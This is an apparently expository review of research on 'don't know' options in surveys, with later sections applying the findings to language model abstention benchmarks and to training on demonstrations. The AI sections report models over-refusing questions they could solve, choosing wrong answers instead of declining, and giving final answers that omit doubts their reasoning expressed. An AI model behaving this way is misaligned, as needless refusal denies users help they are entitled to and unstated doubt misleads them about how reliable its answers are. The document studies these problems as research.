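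The times do not support so strong a conclusion. Only the 196-second version differed significantly from the others, and it also had more words to read. Average times can also hide a few people who hurry. Even so, satisficing theory does not easily explain these figures. The average person in the 186-second version chose "don't know" on about two questions out of 14. If forcing those answers had made people do work they would otherwise have avoided, the forced version should have taken longer, but it didn't. Perhaps the people who would have abstained picked the midpoint instead, which is just as quick.

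Few people seem to have used the option indiscriminately. In each group of three related questions, at most 3% answered "don't know" to all three. Abstentions were most common on a question about whether the United Nations had too little power, at 35% or more, and on the last two questions, about the Queen's dealings with journalists and surrogate motherhood, at around 30%. The high rates on the last two questions fit Krosnick's account of declining motivation, but van de Maat did not vary the question order, so the topics may have been the reason.

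As in the American experiment, the balance of opinion among people who took a side barely changed, except on questions where the public was almost evenly split. On the United Nations question, 51% agreed when they had to answer, but "don't know" was the most common response when it was available. A newspaper could have reported either that a majority wanted a stronger United Nations or that the largest group had no view.

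### The two arguments, step by step

The argument for leaving the option out has three premises.

1. Many people who choose "don't know" have an opinion or could easily form one. This is well supported. The Swedish abstainers' later answers predicted their votes, and the estimate from the online experiment also implies that most abstainers have a preference, though with a wide margin of error.
2. If they cannot abstain, they report that opinion instead of taking another shortcut. The evidence is mixed. Consistency of .70 is much better than guessing would produce, but the larger number of midpoint answers and the lack of extra response time suggest that some people only change shortcuts.
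3. People who really have no opinion add too little noise to matter. This holds for the overall balance of opinion in nearly every experiment. It fails for the least informed, and it fails when a survey reports what share of the public supports something.

The argument for offering the option also needs three premises.

1. Some people have no opinion and will not abstain unless the form invites them to. The answers about invented laws establish the first part, and the 10 skips in 19,240 establish the second for online surveys.
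2. Their answers would mislead whoever uses the survey. That depends on the use. Average support for the eight American policies was 67% without the option, but 59% of all respondents with it, and three policies on which one side had a majority no longer had one.
3. The people who abstain are mostly those without opinions, and the ones who remain represent the rest. This is the weakest premise. In the oil-spill survey, the option seems to have removed mainly opponents. Elkjær and Wlezien also cite Adam Berinsky's finding that, on subjects such as racial integration, people can use the option to conceal views that others would disapprove of.

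People abstain more on harder questions, as Ghassim confirmed in *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses* with more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Satisficing theory and the nonattitude account both predict this, the first because hard questions take more work and the second because fewer people have opinions on them, so deciding between them requires evidence about the answers themselves. Ghassim found such evidence on factual questions, where answers can be marked right or wrong, and concluded that a don't-know option causes some satisficing but becomes more useful as questions get harder.

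### Where each argument holds

Krosnick's argument holds best for familiar issues on which most people have already taken a side, such as abortion or the minimum wage. Few people abstain on these, and leaving out a don't-know option barely affects the overall result. The argument also holds for well-informed people on most issues. If only about 4% of their would-be abstainers guess when the option is missing, nearly all of those who say "don't know" have a real preference. It also holds when interviewers explain the issue at length before asking about it, as they did in the oil-spill survey.

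The argument for offering a don't-know option holds for technical or remote issues, such as the estate tax, the powers of the United Nations or a foreign leader whom many respondents have never heard of. The option matters most for the least informed respondents, and so for any comparison between them and others. Researchers who study whether governments listen more to the rich than to the poor make such comparisons, because richer people tend to know more about politics. Without a don't-know option, these researchers may mistake a difference in how often the two groups guess for a difference of opinion.

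Neither argument is decisive for people who know a little about an obscure issue. The Swedish abstainers were probably in this position, with real but unreliable leanings. Answers from such people would give a survey some information but also add some noise.

Losing answers reduces precision less than it may seem. Losing 15% of the answers widens a survey's margin of error by about 8%, and losing 38.5%, as on the estate tax question, widens it by about 28%. In a sample of 2,400, the larger loss raises the margin from about 2 points to about 2.6. A bias of several points among the least informed is worse than that loss of precision if the survey is meant to describe them. If the survey is meant only to measure the overall balance of opinion on a familiar issue, there is little bias to remove, so even a small loss of precision brings no benefit.

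Researchers can also let people abstain but ask them to reconsider. In *The Effects of Interactive Requests*, Ghassim tested this in the same ten countries. Respondents who tried to move on without answering saw a message asking them to answer, but could still choose to skip. Among respondents who weren't offered a don't-know option, the message reduced skips by 10% to 47%, depending on the question. The absolute effect was small because few people skip questions.

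Such a message could recover opinions from people who skipped out of haste or by accident, while still letting people without an opinion decline. It could also make some of them feel watched and invent an answer. Ghassim found no loss of quality, but could check this only on one factual question, which asked where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The message eliminated only 10% of skips on that question, so it produced few extra answers that could have been wrong. Respondents who had ticked "don't know" never saw the message, because Ghassim reasoned that listing "don't know" as an option already meant accepting it as an answer.

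## Whether don't-know answers hide knowledge

Researchers can mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong, whereas for opinions they have had to rely on indirect signs such as consistency and response times. If people who say "don't know" tend to answer correctly when pressed, they had hidden knowledge, but if they do no better than chance, they probably had none.

A respondent with partial knowledge knows enough to beat chance but too little to be sure of the answer. Suppose a survey asks which of four people is the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and a respondent recognises two of them as senators. She can't say who the Speaker is, so "don't know" is an honest reply. But if she guessed between the other two, she would be right half the time instead of a quarter.

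### Guessing as a personality trait

Researchers usually measure political knowledge by counting right answers, so "don't know" scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. The political scientist Jeffery Mondak challenged this practice in a series of articles beginning with *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (Mondak, 2000). He argued that many unsure people have partial knowledge, and that their personality affects whether they use it. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option* (McMahon, McClain and colleagues, 2024) summarises his objections, explaining that self-confident or competitive people may guess where others abstain. Because wrong guesses lose no points, cautious people end up with lower scores than bold people who know just as much.

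Suppose two people take a test of 20 questions with four options each, and both know 12 of the answers. One says "don't know" to the remaining eight and scores 12. The other guesses at random on those eight, gets two right on average, and scores 14.

In this example, the cautious person's score is accurate and luck inflates the guesser's. Mondak also claimed that such tests understate what cautious people know, but that is true only if they know something about the questions they decline. If both people could rule out two options on each of the eight questions, the guesser would expect to score 16, and the cautious person's 12 would not reflect their partial knowledge. Evidence that some people guess more than others therefore does not establish that "don't know" answers hide knowledge.

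Mondak and his co-authors applied the argument to the gap between men's and women's scores on political knowledge tests. *Using surveys to assess students' political knowledge* quotes a description of this gap as "one of the most robust findings" in political research. If women are less willing to guess, some of the gap may reflect caution rather than a difference in knowledge. Mondak recommended multiple-choice questions without a don't-know option, so that everyone who is unsure has to guess and luck helps people with the same knowledge equally. Exam designers have also tried deducting marks for wrong answers.

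People differ in how readily they guess. McMahon and colleagues gave two tests about autism to 396 school psychologists, audiologists and speech-language pathologists. They calculated each person's guessing rate as the share of questions earning no point that were answered wrongly, rather than marked "don't know" or left blank. On the test with four options per question, this rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. It predicted people's scores better than any other factor in the study, partly because guesses sometimes earn points. People with more years in practice and more clinical experience of autism also guessed more, so personality alone did not explain the differences.

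### Correcting for lucky guesses

Lucky guesses can make a group look much more knowledgeable than it is. Suppose 100 people answer a question with four options, 40 of them know the answer, and the other 60 know nothing about it. In a version of the survey without a "don't know" option, all 60 have to guess. In a version with one, 40 of the 60 choose it and 20 still guess.

| | Without a don't-know option | With a don't-know option |
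|---|---|---|
| Know the answer and give it | 40 | 40 |
| Guess and are right | 15 | 5 |
| Guess and are wrong | 45 | 15 |
| Say "don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Right answers among all 100 people | 55% | 45% |
| Right answers among those who answered | 55% | 75% |

The version without a don't-know option overstates the group's knowledge by 15 points. The version with the option overstates it by five points if the researcher counts everyone, and by 35 points if the researcher counts only those who answered.

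A simple correction recovers the true figure. If people who don't know pick at random among m options, each lucky guess should come with m − 1 wrong ones. With R the share of people who answer correctly and W the share who answer wrongly,

share who know = R − W / (m − 1)

The correction gives 55 − 45/3 = 40% in the first version and 45 − 15/3 = 40% in the second. The scores match because the people who abstained in this example had no hidden knowledge. If some of them had known the answer, the corrected score would have been lower in the version that let them abstain. Researchers can therefore look for hidden knowledge by comparing corrected scores between versions.

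Scores that aren't corrected for guessing are much less informative. Miller and Orr ran a web experiment in which they encouraged don't-know answers, discouraged them, or left out the option. Measured knowledge was highest when they left it out. They recommend this design because a person's willingness to guess then no longer affects the score. That makes comparisons between people fairer, but the higher scores don't show that the public knows more, because forced guesses raise the average even if nobody was hiding knowledge. When McMahon and colleagues replaced every "don't know" and blank on the four-option test with a random answer, the average score rose from 54% to 60%.

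Ghassim's ten-country experiment found the same pattern as in the table: offering a don't-know option on knowledge questions lowered the share of right answers among all responses but raised it among substantive answers. Ghassim concluded in a conference paper that the option makes people less likely to guess or cheat, and that those who still answer are more likely to know. But hidden knowledge could contribute to the same pattern. If two of the 40 people who knew the answer in the example had also ticked "don't know", right answers would have fallen to 43% of all responses and still been 74% of the substantive ones.

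The correction assumes that guesses fall evenly on all the options, but whether they do depends on how plausible the wrong options are. Bullock and Rader (2021), in *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this in a preregistered experiment on a national sample. They found that the number and difficulty of the options strongly affect how much people seem to know. If a question about the vice president lists three film stars as the wrong answers, almost everyone will get it right, and the formula will count most of them as knowing the answer.

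Researchers can estimate the luck rate from the answers if they ask the same question twice. In *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, Cor and Sood describe a model for surveys that people take before and after an event where they may learn the answer. The model assumes that nobody forgets the answer or becomes misinformed in between, so anyone who is wrong the second time must have been guessing both times. The luck rate is the share of these people who were right the first time. If 40 people are wrong the second time and 10 of them were right the first time, a guess succeeds 25% of the time. A question with obviously silly wrong answers would have a higher rate, and researchers could correct for it without relying on the number of options.

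### Best guesses and randomised instructions

The simplest test is to ask people who answer "don't know" for their best guess. Patrick Sturgis, Nick Allum and Patten Smith did this in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), and the guesses were statistically no better than chance. The researchers concluded that don't-know answers concealed little partial knowledge, and advised caution about Mondak's recommendations.

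However, someone who has just said "don't know" may not try very hard to answer. Slight partial knowledge is also hard to detect. If 100 abstainers could each rule out one of four options, about 33 would guess right instead of 25. Chance typically shifts the count by about four either way, so a standard statistical test would miss the difference about half the time. If most of the abstainers knew the answer, the test would very rarely fail to detect it.

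In an experiment published in 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock randomised the instructions instead of using the follow-up question. Some respondents heard a preface encouraging them to say "don't know", and others heard one encouraging them to guess. The respondents came from two American research programmes, the American National Election Studies and Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences. If people had been hiding knowledge, the encouragement to guess should have brought it out.

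On multiple-choice questions, people who were encouraged to guess gave more right answers, but most of the gain was luck. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) report in *A Measurement Gap?* that 60.7% of these people's answers were right, or 47.1% after correcting for guessing, which means about 22% of the right answers were lucky guesses. A neutral preface had the same effect as one that discouraged don't-know answers, so it was the invitation to abstain that changed people's behaviour.

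Open-ended questions test this better, because someone who has to name the chief justice without a list is unlikely to guess correctly. The blog post *Don't Know means, apparently, Don't Know* (2011) quotes Luskin and Bullock's conclusion that encouraging people to guess produced only a slight gain on open-ended questions and a spurious one on closed questions.

Drawing on these two experiments and other research, Cor and Sood estimate that roughly 3% of people who know a fact still mark "don't know." In the earlier example, that is about one of the 40 people who knew the answer, compared with 40 don't-know answers from people who did not. Treating every "don't know" as ignorance would then underestimate the group's knowledge by about one point, while forcing everyone to answer and leaving the scores uncorrected would overestimate it by 15.

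In 2016, Roger Tourangeau, Aaron Maitland and Yanna Yan extended this kind of experiment to science, examining the effects of both question format and encouraging or discouraging don't-know answers. Format matters because surveys of scientific knowledge often use true-or-false questions, on which a blind guess is right half the time. If the 60 uninformed people in the example had guessed on such a question, 30 would have been right, and a group in which 40% knew the answer would have scored 70%.

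### Knowledge, confidence and gender

If people who say "don't know" often have partial knowledge, as Mondak argues, they should on average know more than people who answer wrongly, though less than people who answer correctly. Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, tested this with a statistical model that treats right answers, wrong answers and "don't know" as separate responses. It estimates each person's overall political knowledge from all their responses, and how likely someone with a given level of knowledge is to give each response to each question.

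Jessee found that people who said "don't know" tended to know less than people who answered wrongly. This may be because people have to follow politics a little to confuse the Speaker with the Senate majority leader, and those who have heard of neither can only abstain. The finding also fits the autism tests, on which more experienced people guessed more.

The model estimates general knowledge, however, so it can miss an abstainer who knows little about politics but has a useful hunch about one question. It could also overestimate the knowledge of people who rarely abstain if their lucky guesses make them look well informed. Jessee partly addressed this second problem by comparing people who scored high and low on each of five standard personality traits, including extraversion and anxiety-proneness. In every group, "don't know" indicated less knowledge than a wrong answer did, although personality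 may still affect how often people guess.

In *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021), Matthew Graham analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys conducted between 1993 and 2019. On questions where more people said "don't know", those who did answer tended to be less confident, and the percentage of don't-know answers explained about half the variation in their average confidence. If abstaining depended only on temperament, it should have been about equally common on every question rather than varying with confidence. But Graham compared questions rather than people, so temperament may still affect which of two equally unsure people abstains.

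The finding that don't-know answers hide no knowledge may not fully hold for women. In a reader comment in the online magazine The Argument, one of the two researchers behind the 2011 experiment wrote that women's don't-know answers in their data hid some knowledge, but men's did not. The comment gives no figures. The researcher added that for both sexes these answers usually reflect a real lack of knowledge, and that encouraging people to answer may be wise but removing the option "would be a great mistake".

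### The exception on Mechanical Turk

Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the experiment with randomised instructions on three online platforms. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys gave the same result as the original, but Brown and Pope did find hidden knowledge on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay.

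*Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* gives the results for all 2,613 respondents. The table shows how the averages per person changed when the instructions encouraged guessing instead of "don't know".

| Platform | Change in don't-know answers | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study | −0.14 | −0.06 |
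| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |

On Mechanical Turk, right answers rose by 0.30 per person, almost as much as don't-know answers fell, so most of the workers who switched apparently knew the answer. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because picking at random among three options would have raised right answers by only about 0.11 per person, which is below the lower end of the margin of error around the observed rise.

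Brown and Pope attribute the difference to the workers' experience. People who post tasks on Mechanical Turk often include attention checks, which are questions designed to catch careless workers, and other quality controls. Workers who have learned to avoid errors may say "don't know" unless they are certain. When Brown and Pope encouraged people to say "don't know", the workers gave about as many right answers as people on the other platforms. They gave more than the others only when the instructions encouraged guessing, as one would expect if they knew more but had been holding back. The effect stayed the same size after the researchers adjusted for gender, party, education and age.

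This explanation is plausible but untested, because Brown and Pope did not randomly assign experience with quality checks. People who choose this kind of work may have been more careful to begin with. Some workers may also have looked up answers once the instructions pushed them to respond. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) report that researchers have found search rates as high as 41% in some groups of online respondents, and that people score lower when a survey asks them not to search.

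The results on the other two platforms are also less certain than "replicated" suggests. They are consistent with the original finding but add only modest support to it. The instructions there converted only about one don't-know answer for every seven or eight people, so there was little hidden knowledge to detect. The change in right answers has a margin of error of about 0.2 on each platform, which on Google Surveys is wide enough that all of the converted answers could have been right. When Brown and Pope weighted the election study to match the population, right answers rose by 0.10, and the difference from Mechanical Turk remained statistically significant only with demographic controls.

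### Guesses that favour a party

Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk in 2017, which provides a further check on whether workers hide what they know. They asked nine questions on politically charged facts, such as where Barack Obama was born and whether global warming is happening. One version, like a typical commercial poll, had no don't-know option and included background information and remarks such as "Some people believe Barack Obama was not born in the United States". Another version dropped those remarks, offered "don't know", and told respondents that it was fine not to know and that they should not look anything up.

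In the poll-like version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their party, compared with 21 points in the version with the don't-know option. The gap shrank almost entirely because right answers became about 17 points less common on questions where they suited the respondent's party. The share of right answers did not change on questions where the right answer was unwelcome.

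If workers had been using "don't know" to hide knowledge, right answers should have become less common on both kinds of question. They became less common only where a partisan guess would have been correct, which suggests that the option removed guesses but little knowledge. For example, a Republican who has no idea what happened to unemployment under Joe Biden may still say that it rose. The experiment doesn't rule out Brown and Pope's finding, because people may have firmer beliefs about Obama's birthplace than about the facts in an ordinary knowledge test, and because the two versions differed in several ways.

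Partisan guessing also undermines the standard correction, which assumes that guesses are random. Suppose 60 uninformed people choose between "rose" and "fell", and 45 of them pick the answer that suits their party. The corrected count of people who know the answer will be 30 too high if that answer is right and 30 too low if it is wrong. These errors can cancel over a balanced set of questions, but not on a single one. A don't-know option reduces the problem by removing some guesses, but fewer than 9% of the surveys in a review of 180 media polls offered one.

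Researchers can instead ask people how sure they are. When Shen and colleagues counted only confident right answers as knowledge, the remaining gap between the parties fell by about half. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* describes an experiment with 2,161 people that compared such a format with ordinary multiple choice. People asked to report their certainty looked up fewer answers, and the format measured men's and women's knowledge similarly even when it included a don't-know option. It also lets a cautious respondent name the most likely answer and say that it is only a guess, which reveals partial knowledge that "don't know" would have hidden.

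## Offering a language model a don't-know option

A split-ballot experiment can give both versions of a question to the same language model, because the model's answer in one conversation cannot influence its answer in another. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025, changing only the prompt.

### The argument by analogy

The case for applying survey findings to language models rests on three similarities:

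1. People and models both answer under pressure to respond.
2. Both can give plausible answers that nothing they know supports.
3. Both change their answers when the listed options change.

If all three hold, the argument goes, a don't-know option should affect a model roughly as it affects a survey respondent, preventing many fabrications but also some correct answers.

Survey respondents feel pressure to answer because of the situation, such as an interviewer waiting for a reply or a form with no box for "don't know". A model's tendency to answer comes mostly from its training. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) points out that many common training methods reward a model for producing an answer even when the question cannot be resolved. Rewording a question can therefore remove the pressure on a respondent, but with a model it can only counteract habits that training has already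 formed.

The similarity in unsupported answers is closer, as the chatbots' guesses about PGGB and respondents' guesses about the Monetary Control Act showed.

The third premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion, because it would also be true of a model that always picked the last option on the list. Survey findings are useful for models only if people and models choose a don't-know option on the same kind of question, mainly questions they would otherwise get wrong.

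### Adding "Unknown" to the list

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran the closest equivalent to a survey split ballot. They gave three small commercial models 1,000 true-or-false logic questions and 2,000 four-option questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every question with and without an extra option, "Unknown". Every question had a right answer among its original options, so "Unknown" was never correct. The table gives average percentages for each type of question.

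| Model and question type | Right, without the option | Wrong, without it | Right, with the option | Wrong, with it | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, true or false | 83 | 17 | 64 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, true or false | 73 | 27 | 48 | 7 | 46 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, true or false | 82 | 18 | 67 | 6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four options | 89 | 11 | 87 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, four options | 76 | 24 | 75 | 22 | 3 |
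| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, four options | 89 | 11 | 88 | 10 | 3 |

On the true-or-false questions, the don't-know option raised selective accuracy from 79% to 91%, but it removed more right answers (about 20 per 100 questions) than wrong ones (about 15). It had almost no effect on the four-option questions, even on the hardest test, where GPT-5.4-nano got about half the questions wrong but chose "Unknown" on fewer than 6%.

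Ling and colleagues then re-asked the questions on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right. Since guessing would get 50% right, the standard correction for guessing implies that they knew 66 − 34 = 32% of the answers and that about half of their right answers were lucky guesses. Similarly, an automatic classifier judged that the models' written reasoning had reached the right answer in 41% of the cases where they went on to choose "Unknown".

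There was therefore more knowledge behind these models' "Unknown" replies than behind the don't-know answers of the people whom Sturgis, Allum and Smith asked for a best guess. The models may also have slightly favoured the right answer on many questions, rather than having firm knowledge of a third of them. In that case, "Unknown" would be a sensible reply where mistakes have serious consequences.

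Ling and colleagues attribute the effect to the mere presence of an extra option. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's explanation was that it could not determine the truth value from the premises and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

That remark suggests another explanation. In a logic exercise, "Unknown" is usually a substantive answer, meaning that the stated facts neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that misses one step of a long proof may choose it in the sincere belief that nothing follows, and that would be a mistake about logic and not an abstention. Three of the findings fit this reading:

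- The models chose "Unknown" more often on longer proofs.
- When asked why they had chosen it, they said in at least 95% of cases that the question itself was unanswerable.
- The option had little effect on the science and medicine questions, where "the facts don't settle it" is rarely a plausible answer.

It doesn't explain the cases where the reasoning had already reached the right answer. Those look like real over-refusals.

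Survey researchers had a similar problem with strongly worded filters, which changed what respondents thought they would need to answer the next question. Liang and colleagues avoided the problem by removing "I don't know" from a multiple-choice test, because listing it as an answer made every question formally answerable.

### Taking the right answer off the list

The reverse experiment gives a model only wrong options and a way to decline, much as survey researchers did when they asked people about invented laws. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options each and deleted the right one. They told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and said that a wrong choice would lose a point. The last column of the table covers only questions the model had answered correctly every time when the right option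 was included.

| Model | Right, with the answer listed | Abstained after its removal | Chose a wrong option despite having solved the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 88% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 79% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96% | 90% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 86% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 48% | 46% |

Lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the errors in the last column. GPT-5 had shown that it could work out the answer, but it still chose a wrong option on one question in ten when the correct one was missing. The problem was worse outside mathematics, where GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 47% of 340 questions from a range of subjects. Kim and Jung caution that those questions also differed in other ways, such as having fewer options.

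The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the stated penalty. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it had solved. The rate was 33% with a general instruction about uncertainty, and 9% when the prompt explicitly said there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points moved the rate by at most about one percentage point. The explicit instruction may work so well because it gives the model information about the test as well as permission to decline. A user who doesn't realize a question is flawed will not supply that information.

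Kim and Jung didn't offer "ABSTAIN" on the original questions, so their experiment cannot detect over-refusal. A model that abstained whenever it could would have had a perfect score. Their results are compatible with those of Ling and colleagues, because a model can decline too often when the answer is there and too rarely when it isn't.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Most users type a question without listing any options. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on both such questions and multiple-choice ones. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal taste. Others concern events after the model's training, don't make clear what the user wants, or leave out a necessary fact. For example, a user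 asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed ignorance, added a serious caveat or pointed out what was missing. Another language model classified the replies and agreed with human judgments 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly 100% on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones.

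A system prompt, a standing instruction given to the model before the user's question, described when the model should abstain. It raised recall without causing many more unwarranted abstentions, which resembles the effect of explicitly inviting don't-know answers in a survey. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt gave the models a better grasp of uncertainty. It may have helped them recognise the listed types of question. That would be useful, but it would help little with a well-posed question whose answer the model doesn't know.

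Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The extra training made answers more accurate but reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. Abstention also tended to fall when one of the models reasoned for longer. The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer omitted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't mention it.

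The models in AbstentionBench are now several generations old, but later work has repeated its finding about reasoning. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions from AbstentionBench and on school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. Every reasoning model was still worse at abstaining than at answering. The non-reasoning versions were better at abstaining than the reasoning versions, though the difference came mainly from four of the six pairs. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions to robots, found that GPT-5.4 also abstained less when it was set to reason more.

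Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people. The 83 participants in the analysis were better at spotting unanswerable questions than any of the reasoning models, and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones, although they had usually detected the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the people because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before explaining their choice.

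Models that carry out tasks with software tools have the same weakness. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a single flaw that should have made the model stop, such as contradictory instructions. On average, the models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly and 59% of the flawed ones. When the flaw appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the model had seen it. Newer Claude and Gemini models stopped more reliably than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at stopping, which suggests that more capable models need not abstain less. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones.

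### Giving models a questionnaire

Some researchers survey language models and compare their answers with those of a human population. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to pick whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the untuned models' choices were spread almost evenly, even on questions like whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "no". These answers are nonattitudes by Converse's standard, because they depend on the layout and hardly at all on the question.

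Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether changes in wording affect models the way they affect people. One of their five changes added "Don't know" to 126 questions that already had a middle answer. People without an opinion then move from the middle to the new option, as they did in van de Maat's Dutch experiment. None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five changes, and all of them reacted to typing errors, which people ignore. People who are sure of their opinions are less affected by wording, but in seven of the models certainty made no difference. These models are old, and *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models' sensitivity to wording did mirror human biases.

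Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, extends the analogy by proposing that models satisfice. Li had three Llama models sort 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution, then reordered the options, moved them within the prompt, or asked what the main contribution was *not*. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed. The larger models' labels changed less, which fits Krosnick's claim that satisficing falls as ability rises.

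But any uncertain answerer would be easy to sway this way, whether or not it was saving effort. A stronger sign of satisficing would be that a model gave fewer needless don't-know answers when it reasoned more. AbstentionBench found that more reasoning reduces abstention, but on questions where abstaining was right. Li's tests are good for finding answers that rest on superficial cues, but they don't establish that a model is saving effort as a bored respondent would.

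### Where the analogy fails

A model does not get tired or bored, so Krosnick's main objection to the don't-know option does not apply to it. Models still decline to answer questions they can answer, as Ling and colleagues found. A survey designer can reduce this problem by shortening the questionnaire or asking the hard questions earlier, but a developer has to find out which features of a prompt cause the model to abstain unnecessarily.

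A language model also doesn't feel embarrassment, so developers have no reason to reassure it that it is fine not to know, as some surveys reassure respondents. Kim and Jung's results suggest that developers should instead copy another survey practice, stating explicitly when to abstain.

Models and people sometimes decline the same questions, but their reasons may differ. In the European Social Survey, the two questions people most often left unanswered were about their position between left and right (15%) and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13%). *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that, for each question, at least one model refused to answer at all. The people may have had no view or wanted to keep it private. The models' developers probably trained them to stay out of such disputes, in which case their refusals are not evidence about the limits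 of their knowledge.

A survey estimates something about a population, while an assistant serves one person at a time. A few random answers may barely change a survey's overall result, but a drug dose that is too high for one user is not offset by one that is too low for another. Losing some answers makes a survey slightly less precise, but a user whose question the assistant needlessly declines gets no help. Accuracy for individuals and accuracy for the population can differ even when models stand in for survey respondents. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the simulated population less realistic.

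Most of the survey evidence concerns opinions, so researchers had to rely on indirect signs such as the consistency of people's answers. Those signs are less reliable in a model. Ling and colleagues found that when a model chose "Unknown" once, it usually did so on three further attempts, including on questions it could solve, so consistently choosing it is not evidence that the model doesn't know the answer. For factual questions, a developer can instead remove the don't-know option and mark the model's answers. The experiments on political knowledge are therefore a better guide for assistants than those on opinions. When a user asks for the assistant's own opinion, neither kind helps much, and developers have to decide what they want it to say.

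For training, the most important difference between a don't-know option and a demonstration is how long the effect lasts. An option in a prompt affects one answer, while a demonstration affects the model's later answers to everyone. Ling and colleagues saw a hint of this in Google's Gemma 4 models. After training to follow instructions, the smaller models chose "Unknown" on solvable questions more often than before, though the difference had largely disappeared in the two largest. Such a change may take few examples, since *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains.

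Split-ballot experiments provide little evidence about lasting changes of this kind, because they compare people who saw different forms for a few minutes. The nearest case in the survey research is Brown and Pope's sample of Mechanical Turk workers, who hid knowledge, perhaps because of past quality checks. If that explanation is right, a habit of abstaining can carry over to questions where it does harm. A developer would discover this in a trained model only by testing it on questions unlike its demonstrations.

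## When the demonstrator and the model know different things

A training set can teach a model to fabricate even if every answer in it is true. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk. People who write demonstrations know things that the model does not, and a model that imitates them learns to answer as though it knew those things too.

### Schulman's argument

According to The Decoder's account of the talk, Schulman described a pretrained model as a web of facts, and fine-tuning as learning to turn those facts into replies. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to answer from the facts it has. Another demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the model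 learns to produce a title without having that fact.

The argument has four premises:

1. The writer knows the answer and writes it down.
2. The model does not know it, and the writer cannot see that.
3. Training makes the written answer more likely either way, because it compares the model's words with the writer's words and ignores what the model knows.
4. Training also changes how the model answers other questions.

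It follows that the model becomes more likely to assert things it cannot support.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and points out that the model might simply memorise the reply, which would do no harm but would not help with other questions. It might instead learn a general habit of giving plausible answers, which could carry over to new questions like any other habit learned from demonstrations.

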